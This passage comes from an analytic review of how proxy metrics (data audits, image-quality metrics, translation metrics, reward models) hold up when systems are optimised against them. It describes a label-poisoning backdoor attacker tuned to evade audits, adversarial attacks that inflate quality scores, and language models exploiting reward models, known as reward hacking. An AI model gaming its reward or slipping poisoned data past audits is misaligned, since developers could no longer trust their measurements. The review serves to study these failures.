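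Dey and Islam attribute this to the coarse score, which fits the earlier argument about scores that guide a search. But this attacker can compute every candidate's score in advance, so it doesn't need to search. A simpler explanation may be that few dogs in CIFAR-10 have mostly cats for neighbours, while more may be only slightly closer to the typical dog than to the typical cat.

The evidence is less clear on whether the reversal extends to the safety of the retrained model, which is what the developer cares about. In a further experiment, Dey and Islam had each audit delete 5% of the data and trained three models for each combination of attacker and audit. The figures are the share of patterned dogs that the model called cats, which is 6% even for a model trained on correct labels.

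| | Developer uses prototype audit | Developer uses neighbourhood audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker hides from prototype audit | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Attacker hides from neighbourhood audit | 15.8% | 13.8% |

Switching to the audit that the attacker had not targeted did not reliably help. In the first row, the neighbourhood audit caught 45% of the false labels and the prototype audit only 28%, yet switching lowered attack success by just two points. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. In the second row, switching made the model slightly worse. Dey and Islam conclude that catching more false labels stops helping after a certain point.

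The same table allows a comparison that the paper doesn't discuss. When each audit faces its own attacker, the neighbourhood audit leaves 13.8% and the prototype audit 24.2%, the reverse of their order under the ordinary attack. Most of that gap existed before any deletion, because the attacker who hid from the neighbourhood audit started with a weaker attack. If the audit forced the attacker to accept a weaker attack, that is a real benefit. But the comparison is fair only if both attackers worked under equally strict limits, which is hard to establish when the two scores are on different scales. The result is therefore only weak evidence of a reversal in safety.

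The experiment also used only one dataset, one type of model and one working trigger, and the reversal comes from one pair of classes. The attacker could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to, and did not redesign the attack around the audit. A stronger attacker would probably do better against both audits, and the audits' ranking might change again. DINOv2 separates CIFAR-10's classes very well without any training on them, so neighbour counts could be less informative for medical scans or satellite images.

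Finally, these audits assess training data, not the quality of a model's output. The attacker chose from a fixed pool of 50,000 pictures, whereas a chatbot can write answers unlike any its evaluators have seen. The experiment shows that a metric sensibly chosen from static tests can be the wrong one in a working system, but it doesn't show how often this happens with reward models or LLM judges.

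### Image and video metrics

Engineers have long used automatic quality scores to tune video encoders, compare photo restoration methods and rank image search results. Many recent metrics are neural networks that estimate how good a picture would look to a viewer, without access to an undistorted original. Researchers normally rank these metrics in a static evaluation, by how well their scores correlate with viewers' average ratings.

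*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tests 15 metrics against nine attacks. Each attack changes pixels slightly to raise the score without improving the picture. Some attacks add the same precomputed pattern to every image, and others adjust each image separately.

Their main robustness score compares the largest change that a metric's scale allows with the change an attack actually causes, and takes the base-10 logarithm of the ratio:

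robustness = average of log₁₀( largest possible change / actual change )

A value of 1 means a typical attack moves the score by a tenth of the possible change, and a value of 0 means the attack moves the score by the full amount.

Of the 15 metrics, MDTVSFA, a video metric, agreed best with viewers. Its robustness score was 0.99, third behind META-IQA (1.17) and NIMA (1.15), while the worst metric, FPR, scored −0.23. MDTVSFA ranked seventh on a simpler measure, the average rise in the metric's score. The metric that agreed best with viewers was therefore also fairly robust, so there is no clean reversal.

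In one comparison within the study, however, the more accurate metric was also much harder to fool. That metric, MDTVSFA, builds on an earlier one, VSFA, and uses the same type of image network, but its developers trained it on four collections of videos instead of one. On average, the attacks raised VSFA's score by 90% of its normal range and MDTVSFA's by 28%. MDTVSFA may have been harder to fool because the wider training data removed some of the quirks that attacks rely on.

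The two rankings don't match closely either. Antsiferova and colleagues describe MDTVSFA as the only metric that combined good overall stability with high correlations, which implies that other accurate metrics were easier to attack. The adaptive ranking also depends on the attack, so there is no single one to compare with the static ranking. For example, MANIQA was the most robust metric against fixed patterns but came twelfth against a basic attack that adjusts each image in steps.

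The contrast is sharper between learned metrics and simple formulas. PSNR, an old measure, compares a picture with its original pixel by pixel, so any change to a pixel lowers the score. It matches viewers' judgments less well than learned metrics do, but it is hard to inflate. Antsiferova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ghildyal and Liu, which concluded that among metrics with access to the original, the more accurate learned ones were less robust than traditional ones.

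That is a reversal in robustness, but it doesn't establish a ranking inversion, since a learned metric might still order attacked pictures better than PSNR does. Testing this would require viewers' ratings of the attacked pictures, which Antsiferova and colleagues did not collect. They instead estimated the damage from the attacks using simple formulas, including PSNR.

Some encoders include a setting that optimises video for VMAF, a learned metric. Antsiferova and colleagues mention a 2021 comparison of video encoders in which the leaders by VMAF differed from the leaders by viewers' ratings. Optimising for LPIPS, another learned metric, tends to make pictures brighter. These cases show metrics failing on adapted output, but not whether a different metric would have done better. More recent papers, including *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) and *BiRQA* (2026), treat robustness as a design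 goal for image metrics.

Viewers' ratings can also be manipulated, so screening methods try to remove or discount bad raters before averaging. Saupe (2025), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, directly compared the ranks of these methods. The study simulated 30 honest people rating 20 images on a five-point scale, then added five bad raters. In one test, the bad raters answered at random. In the other, a search algorithm chose their answers to cause the largest possible error for each screening method separately. Saupe repeated this on 250 simulated datasets.

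Six methods appeared in both tests. ESQR, which gives less weight to ratings that are surprising given the others for the same image, ranked fifth against random raters and first under attack. Five of the fifteen pairs of methods changed order. ZREC, the best method against random raters, had an average error of 0.12 points there and 0.35 under attack, while ESQR's error rose from 0.15 to 0.29. LPCC, a method from an international standard, came last in both tests because it discarded many honest raters. Under attack, all three standardised screening rules in the test did slightly or considerably worse than no screening.

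SUREAL, another screening method, gives more weight to raters whose answers look consistent. In a separate test with a continuous rating scale, one bad rater appeared perfectly consistent in 245 of 250 attacks and received all the weight, so the 30 honest raters had no influence on the result.

Unlike many robustness studies, Saupe's design meets the requirement that each method face its own attacker. However, the raters were simulated from a single dataset, and the true quality values came from SUREAL's own statistical model. The differences between most methods in the random test were also small, so their order there may not mean much.

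### Machine translation

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has compared translation systems since 2006 and also runs a competition between metrics. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Mathur, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes a round that judged metrics against human annotations that mark and classify the errors in each translation.

Developers don't only use these metrics to report results. Many systems draft several translations and use a metric to select one. The simplest way is best-of-n with a metric that reads the source text and the translation. Another is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses a metric M that compares a translation with a reference, normally one written by a person. No human reference exists for a new text, so the system treats its own drafts y₁ to yₙ as references and selects

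the draft yᵢ with the highest average of M(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all drafts yⱼ

The winner is the draft that most resembles the others, as the metric measures resemblance.

#### Automatic and human rankings in 2025

In August 2025, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, an automatic ranking of that year's systems. For most language pairs, it averaged up to five scores, three from metrics trained to imitate human ratings and two from LLM judges. They warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for these metrics and that some had used the judges' grading method as a reward.

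*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), published in November, reports the human results and lists biased automatic scores among its main findings. Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, won in 14 language pairs. The metrics overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, but it was still a good system for its size and the strongest entry in the category for smaller, openly available models.

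The scores for English to Egyptian Arabic suggest where the exaggeration came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only eighth overall for that pair. All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher (0.388 to 0.267 on XCOMET, for instance), but both LLM judges scored Gemini higher (84.5 to 75.0 from the judge based on GPT-4.1). Averaging five scores gives limited protection if three of them tend to be wrong in the same way. The judges may have their own bias towards text from large language models, so their agreement with the overall human result doesn't prove that they are better metrics.

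These rankings compare translation systems, not metrics. They show that adaptation can put the wrong system first, but not which metric one should have used.

#### Why related metrics inherit the bias

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether a developer can avoid the problem by selecting translations with one metric and checking them with another. They drew 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, used various metrics to pick a winner, and scored each winner with all the other metrics. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by choosing the most likely next piece of text at each step.

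Selecting with MetricX, a trained metric, greatly improved MetricX's own scores. It also raised the average on XCOMET-XXL from 82.3 to 85.5 and on CometKiwi from 76.8 to 79.0, neither of which was used in the selection. Scores based on word and character overlap with a human reference fell sharply. Human raters, who examined 400 passages in each of six language pairs, agreed with neither group of metrics. They generally rated selection by a single metric no better than greedy decoding, and in four cases significantly worse, even though scores on other trained metrics had improved.

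A little algebra explains how the bias passes from one metric to another. Suppose again that each score is quality plus a normal error independent of quality, and that the errors of the selecting and checking metrics are equally spread and correlated at ρ. The selected drafts have a positive error on the selecting metric, say δ on average. The checking metric then overstates the quality of the same drafts by

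ρ × δ

The second metric gives a fair check if ρ is 0, but repeats 70% of the exaggeration if ρ is 0.7. A high ρ is plausible for metrics trained on similar human ratings, and the WMT25 organisers noted that such metrics' scores are often highly correlated.

In one of Kovacs and colleagues' examples, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the Chinese reply says it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent English version that says the seller is out of stock, which the human rater marked as a serious accuracy error. Both metrics scored this version above the greedy translation, which was clumsier but correct. CometKiwi and an older metric, COMET22, scored it lower than the greedy translation.

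Minimum Bayes risk decoding seems prone to such errors because the metric may compare drafts only with each other, not with the source text. A fluent mistake that appears in many drafts will then score well. Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this was because older translation systems wrote less fluently and selection improved their fluency, whereas newer models are already fluent, so selection mostly makes their translations less accurate. If so, the same metric can be useful for selecting one model's drafts and harmful for another's.

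#### A possible inversion

The table compares the metrics using the human ratings from this experiment. It gives the average error score of the translations each metric selected, for the two language pairs where Kovacs and colleagues tested all five metrics. Lower scores are better.

| Text | Greedy | COMET22 | MetricX | MetricX-QE | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 1.99 | 3.47 | 3.28 | 2.52 | 3.74 |
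| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 3.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.87 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 2.97 | 3.37 | 2.60 | 5.43 | 3.83 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 4.16 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.83 | 2.62 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.01 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 2.28 | 2.21 |

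Kovacs and colleagues list the four metrics on the right, but not COMET22, among the top performers in WMT's 2023 metrics competition. Yet of the five, COMET22 selected the translations with the fewest errors in five of the seven rows, which is the pattern expected from a ranking inversion in output quality.

The evidence is thin, though. Kovacs and colleagues don't make this comparison or test it for significance, and only one person rated each translation. COMET22 also beat plain greedy decoding in only three of the seven rows, so its advantage was mostly that it did less harm. Its selections overlapped with the human references almost as much as the greedy translations did, while the other four metrics' selections overlapped much less. Selecting with COMET22 may simply have changed the output less, which would mean that it applied less optimisation pressure with the same number of drafts.

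## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better model?

A more accurate reward model usually gives better results if the developer only uses it to choose among drafts. When the developer trains a language model on the reward model's scores, accuracy is a much weaker guide, and in some tests the more accurate reward model has given the worse result. Some of these reversals come from gaming, as in the tax example. Others happen because an accurate reward model can give the learning algorithm too little information to learn from, even if nothing exploits its errors.

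### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. It learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, an answer that somebody preferred and an answer that they rejected. Developers normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on their scores, r₁ and r₂:

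P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

If the scores are 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average of

log( 1 + exp( r(rejected) − r(preferred) ) )

which is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far above the rejected one. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing.

Developers then grade the reward model by its pairwise accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen. RewardBench, a public benchmark from 2024, made this routine. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, and covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

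The reward model can then select answers by best-of-n, or it can guide training. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the language model changes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. If a reward model labels that set, it never scores the answers the language model writes after training begins.

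### The gold-model experiments

Researchers need many measurements to track how true quality changes as a model is optimised, and human ratings are too expensive for that. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3-style language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

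They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so a thousand drafts give a d of about 2.4. The gold score, counted from the starting model's average, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n gives its best results at about 150 drafts and falls back to the starting quality at roughly 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and the formula correctly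 predicted results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so equal values of d don't mean equal optimization pressure across the two methods.

This rise and fall is the classic pattern of overoptimisation, but it describes one metric at a time. The same experiments are fairly reassuring about how metrics rank against each other. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that error. So the proxies that looked better in static evaluation generally stayed better under optimisation.

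That setting favoured static evaluation, though. All the proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they probably made similar errors. A developer choosing a reward model today compares models from different companies, built on different language models and trained on different preferences.

### How well accuracy predicts results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and results directly. They built ten reward models that differed in the share of training labels the researchers had flipped at random. Each one took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 pairings. They measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, against it. The outcome was the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered:

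(gold score after optimising the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimising the gold model − starting gold score)

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems harsh for 0.75. More worryingly, they found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy led to quite different outcomes. The test was an easy one for accuracy, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were. Even so, the most accurate proxy often failed to produce the best model. Its average reciprocal rank (1 for first place, ½ for second, and so on) was 0.52 under PPO, about what it would get by always coming second.

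Accuracy would be enough if errors were normal and independent of quality. In that case, a reward model whose scores correlate with quality at r has a pairwise accuracy of

½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.6 then means an accuracy of 70%, and a correlation of 0.9 means 86%. Since r also determines how much best-of-n improves quality, accuracy would tell a developer everything. Wen and colleagues compared their results with the curve that these assumptions imply, and several reward models fell well off it. With one gold model, the true score hardly fell as the number of drafts grew. With another, it fell noticeably for almost every proxy, at similar levels of accuracy.

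The choice of answers in the accuracy test also matters. The most predictive tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and excellent answers with middling ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises the language model further, so the reward model spends more of the run scoring good answers. Taking the test answers from the language model about to be optimised did not consistently improve prediction. Using more answers per prompt made little difference, with the rank correlation for PPO rising from 0.64 with two answers to 0.67 with five.

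Wen's gold models were still reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had people judge the trained models instead. The team had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and another became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train a separate copy of the language model on each reward model's choices. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes.

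The table gives each trained copy's Arena score, with a margin of about 10 points either way. It also shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over five benchmarks with automatic checks.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
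| OffsetBias-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The most accurate one produced the best model, but higher accuracy did not always produce a better model. InternLM2-20B was more accurate than the smaller InternLM2-7B, yet the model trained on its choices scored 31 points lower than the one trained on InternLM2-7B's, a difference far outside the margin of error.

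Frick and colleagues then asked which static measures would have predicted the Arena scores. The best was pairwise accuracy on 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 chatbots. Their evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. How closely each reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots matched the human ranking had almost no correlation with those results. A reward model may be able to rank chatbots by recognising the general style of the stronger ones, but training requires it to tell apart several answers by the same chatbot. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose one for comparing models.

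A reward model's performance in its weakest area also seemed to matter more than its average performance. Predictions improved when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst, and the correlation peaked at 0.80. They propose that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

These correlations rest on nine reward models, so a figure of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also tried many combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlation is likely to be partly due to luck. Their experiment used DPO and a single starting model, and they warn that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

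RewardBench did worse than any of this. Among the nine, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena score. This may be partly because the team deliberately picked reward models near the top of RewardBench, where small differences in score may mean little. Adaptation may also have contributed. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared scores on the old benchmark and a new one. The two agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the researchers' own, which the researchers take as a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to the first version. If so, RewardBench had also become a proxy metric under pressure, with reward model developers adapting to it.

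### Measuring the gap between proxy and truth

A benchmark could try to predict how far a reward model's scores will drift from true quality under pressure. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned that drift into a single number, γ. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 drafts on mathematics problems and fitted one curve to the true score, f(x), and another to the reward model's own score, g(x), where x is the square root of the KL divergence. Then

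γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

with both areas running from zero to the highest pressure tested. A γ of 0 means that the reward model's score matched the truth all the way.

Suppose that f(x) = x(1 − 0.2x), g(x) = x(1 − 0.05x), and the test stops at x = 2.4, which is about a thousand drafts. The area between the curves is 0.69 and the area under f is 1.96, so γ is 0.35. True quality is still rising when the test stops. Kim and colleagues call γ the "degree of overoptimization", but it measures how much the reward model overstates or understates improvement, so it can be large before quality starts to fall.

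The team measured γ for 14 reward models, then scored them on 16 static test designs. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these designs explained. The table's ranges cover two language models and two measures of true quality, one based on a strong reward model and the other on whether the final answer was correct.

| Correct answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | Variation in γ explained |
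|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 1–3% |
| One, written by a person | One, from a randomly chosen model | 22–25% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 60–82% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 7–21% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 74–92% |
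| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 84–94% |

The top row shows the design RewardBench uses for mathematics, which was almost useless here. Its correct solutions came from people, who skip steps, while its wrong ones came from a language model that tended to write at length. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 407 for machine-written ones. A reward model could therefore do well or badly on this test because it favored a certain length or style, regardless of how well it judged mathematics. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, much of the difference disappeared and the explained variation roughly tripled.

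Using wrong answers from different models also helped, because three of them gave the reward model more ways to fail, while three restylings of one wrong answer added little. In the bottom row, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores all three correct answers above all three wrong ones. Best-of-n is similarly demanding, because a single overrated answer can spoil the selection.

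γ is useful only if it predicts results that developers care about. It correlates strongly with best-of-n results on the same problems, but this is partly because both come from letting the reward model pick among drafts. γ also explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results, which is better evidence that it is useful.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless warn against designing a benchmark only to track γ. One design explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, where another design explained over 83%. They compare this to Goodhart's law, but the gap is small for a set of 14 reward models and can be explained without it. Researchers measure γ with best-of-n, so the benchmark that best predicts γ is a benchmark for best-of-n rather than for PPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on ranking every answer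 in strict order.

### Accurate but slow to learn from

The Princeton researchers Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out why order isn't enough for training. Take a simplified language model that has one adjustable weight for each possible answer and gives an answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. Reinforcement learning then changes each weight at the rate

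P(y) × ( r(y) − average r )

where P(y) is the current probability of answer y, and the average covers everything the model might write. An answer gains weight if it scores above average, and it gains faster if the model already writes it often.

Consider five equally likely answers. Reward model A scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and reward model B scores them 2.98, 2.99, 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02. Both rank the answers correctly, so both are perfectly accurate. But the best answer gains weight at a rate of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 under A and 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 under B, a hundred times slower. Best-of-n would pick the same answer under either model, because it uses only the order. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

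They define reward variance as the spread of scores over the language model's own likely answers, and prove that low variance means slow training. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −⅓, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. In this example, multiplying B's scores by 100 would fix the problem. The problem is harder to fix if the reward model uses most of its scale to separate fluent text from gibberish, because the language model rarely writes gibberish and its plausible answers all get nearly the same score.

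One theorem about this simplified language model shows that, for any starting point, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it quickly. The inaccurate reward model gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others. It may rank the others wrongly, but this hardly matters because training moves the language model straight to the good answer.

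Which reward model works best also depends on the language model being trained. Suppose that one reward model gives a high score only to good answer G, and another only to good answer H. If a language model sometimes writes G but almost never H, the first reward model trains it quickly and the second hardly at all. The reverse is true for a language model that sometimes writes H but almost never G. So a benchmark that ranks reward models the same way for all language models can't be right for every one of them.

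To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A strong reward model supplied the ground truth. They also made a sixth reward model, with perfect accuracy but low variance, by moving the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order. It improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. For the first couple of passes, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with the ground truth itself.

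The negative correlation owes a lot to the artificial reward model, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. The other five give a less dramatic picture:

| Share of training comparisons that used the language model's own answers | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
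| Accuracy on other models' answers | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Variance and accuracy on the language model's own answers both fall from left to right, so we can't tell from these five reward models which matters more. Accuracy on other models' answers (bottom row), which is what a public benchmark measures, is highest for the reward model in the last column. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained language models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who relied on benchmark accuracy would have picked one of them.

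High variance can also be misleading. In another test with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest variance for every language model. Training on it raised its own score the most, but true quality didn't increase to match because the reward model was inaccurate. At any given level of true quality, the more accurate reward models had usually moved the language model less far from its starting point. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes declined.

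### Errors that help

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* describes a problem where correct scores are too close together. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score can be better than a correct one, because training tends to get stuck on common but mediocre answers.

In the paper's numerical example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. Suppose the language model starts by writing the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, with the other 79% spread thinly over many bad answers. The average reward is then −0.62. Under the rule above, the best answer gains weight at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times faster. The mediocre answer crowds out all the others, including the best one, whose probability falls.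 Once the language model writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and any further change is very slow.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. Only the best answer now scores above average, so the mediocre answer's weight no longer grows and training moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes that learning about one answer doesn't affect the others. If the mediocre and best answers have enough in common, learning one may help the model learn the other, and the mediocre answer need not be an obstacle.

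In the same analysis, some errors do little harm. An overrated bad answer generally won't become more common if its score is still below the average. An error on a very rare answer also has little effect on a training run of limited length, whereas in best-of-n, an error on one answer in a thousand was enough to ruin metric A. But for this to hold in the theorem, the answer must be exponentially rarer as the run gets longer.

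A similar problem affects partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions in the same response, one of which might be to start with a verb. When each instruction was worth half a point, the model sometimes learned only the one it already followed more often, but it could learn both when it got a point only for following both. If the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both scoring schemes tended to work. So an all-or-nothing score can slow training because it gives little guidance, but it can also keep the model from learning only half the task.

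Shang and colleagues used these ideas to revise pairwise accuracy so that it doesn't count a mistake if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the language model's current average. They tested the revised metric on 13 reward models and four language models, again using a reward model as the ground truth. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory explains how accuracy can fail but hasn't yet produced a good replacement.

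### RewardBench 2 and the effect of lineage

The strongest evidence that a more accurate reward model produces a better model comes from RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI built as a harder successor to RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to find the one correct answer among four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most of the prompts come from real conversations that hadn't appeared in other benchmarks.

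Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The study included many more reward models than any of the training studies, but they ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among nine leading products. Choosing among 16 answers also applies only light selection pressure, so the result is weak evidence about rare flaws that would appear only among thousands of answers.

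The result was different when the team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Very weak reward models gave weaker results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60, so extra accuracy brought no visible benefit past a modest standard.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this, often bringing no improvement. They were built on a different line of models from the one being trained. Even a slight difference could matter. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same base model, yet reward models built on the first were poor at training the second. Results also suffered, though less, when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with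 other benchmarks, and advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. The answers in the best-of-n test came from the same language model that PPO started from, and benchmark scores still predicted those results well. So the mismatched reward models could apparently rank that model's answers sensibly. There are at least two possible explanations. The reward models may have scored likely answers too close together, as Razin's theory would predict, or they may have misjudged the new kinds of answer that appeared during training. Measuring reward variance in these runs would help decide between these explanations.

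Newer benchmarks have not solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise which of two otherwise good answers a particular user wants. The best model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area. The paper describes the benchmark as a strong predictor of downstream performance, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Those figures beat the two rival benchmarks in the study, but with only six reward models they are indistinguishable from chance. The language model that produced the answers also had only half a billion parameters, and an LLM judge graded them.

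### Telling exploitation from slow learning

A developer can often tell the two causes apart by plotting the reward model's score and true quality over the course of training. If the score keeps climbing while quality stalls or falls, the language model is exploiting the reward model's errors. If both barely move, the reward model is giving the language model too little to learn from, or the language model has settled on a mediocre answer.

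By this test, the decline in the gold-model experiments is exploitation, although the proxies mostly kept their order. RM-Gemma-2B's own score rose a lot without a matching rise in quality, which also points to exploitation. The slow progress under Razin's perfectly accurate reward model can only come from learning dynamics, because its ranking of outputs contains no errors to exploit. The trouble caused by Shang's mediocre answers must also come from learning dynamics, because it occurs even when the reward is exactly right.

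The reversals in larger experiments are harder to attribute to slow learning or exploitation. Frick and colleagues measured human votes only at the end of training, so InternLM2-20B's poor showing could have either cause. Their DPO training used only answers from the starting model, which limits exploitation but doesn't rule it out, since the reward model chose each preferred answer from 16. *RewardBench 2* reports the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which would hide most of a late decline. Slow learning therefore seems the more likely explanation when a reward model did badly even at its best checkpoint. The failure of RewardBench's mathematics design in Kim's study is easier to explain, since the test partly measured a preference for length or style.

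Longer training can help when an accurate reward model works slowly, but it makes exploitation of the reward model worse. The best reward model for a few passes through the data may therefore be the wrong one for a much longer run, even with the same language model.

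## How reliable is a language model as judge once outputs are selected to please it?

An LLM judge can agree with people as often as people agree with one another and still put an answer with no content at the top of a leaderboard. A few experiments have compared judges before and after training a model against them, and in some, the judge that scored better on fixed outputs was easier to exploit. These experiments used small models, though, and in one of them the trained model's outputs also misled the judge that supplied the ground truth.

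### How a judge works and how developers check it

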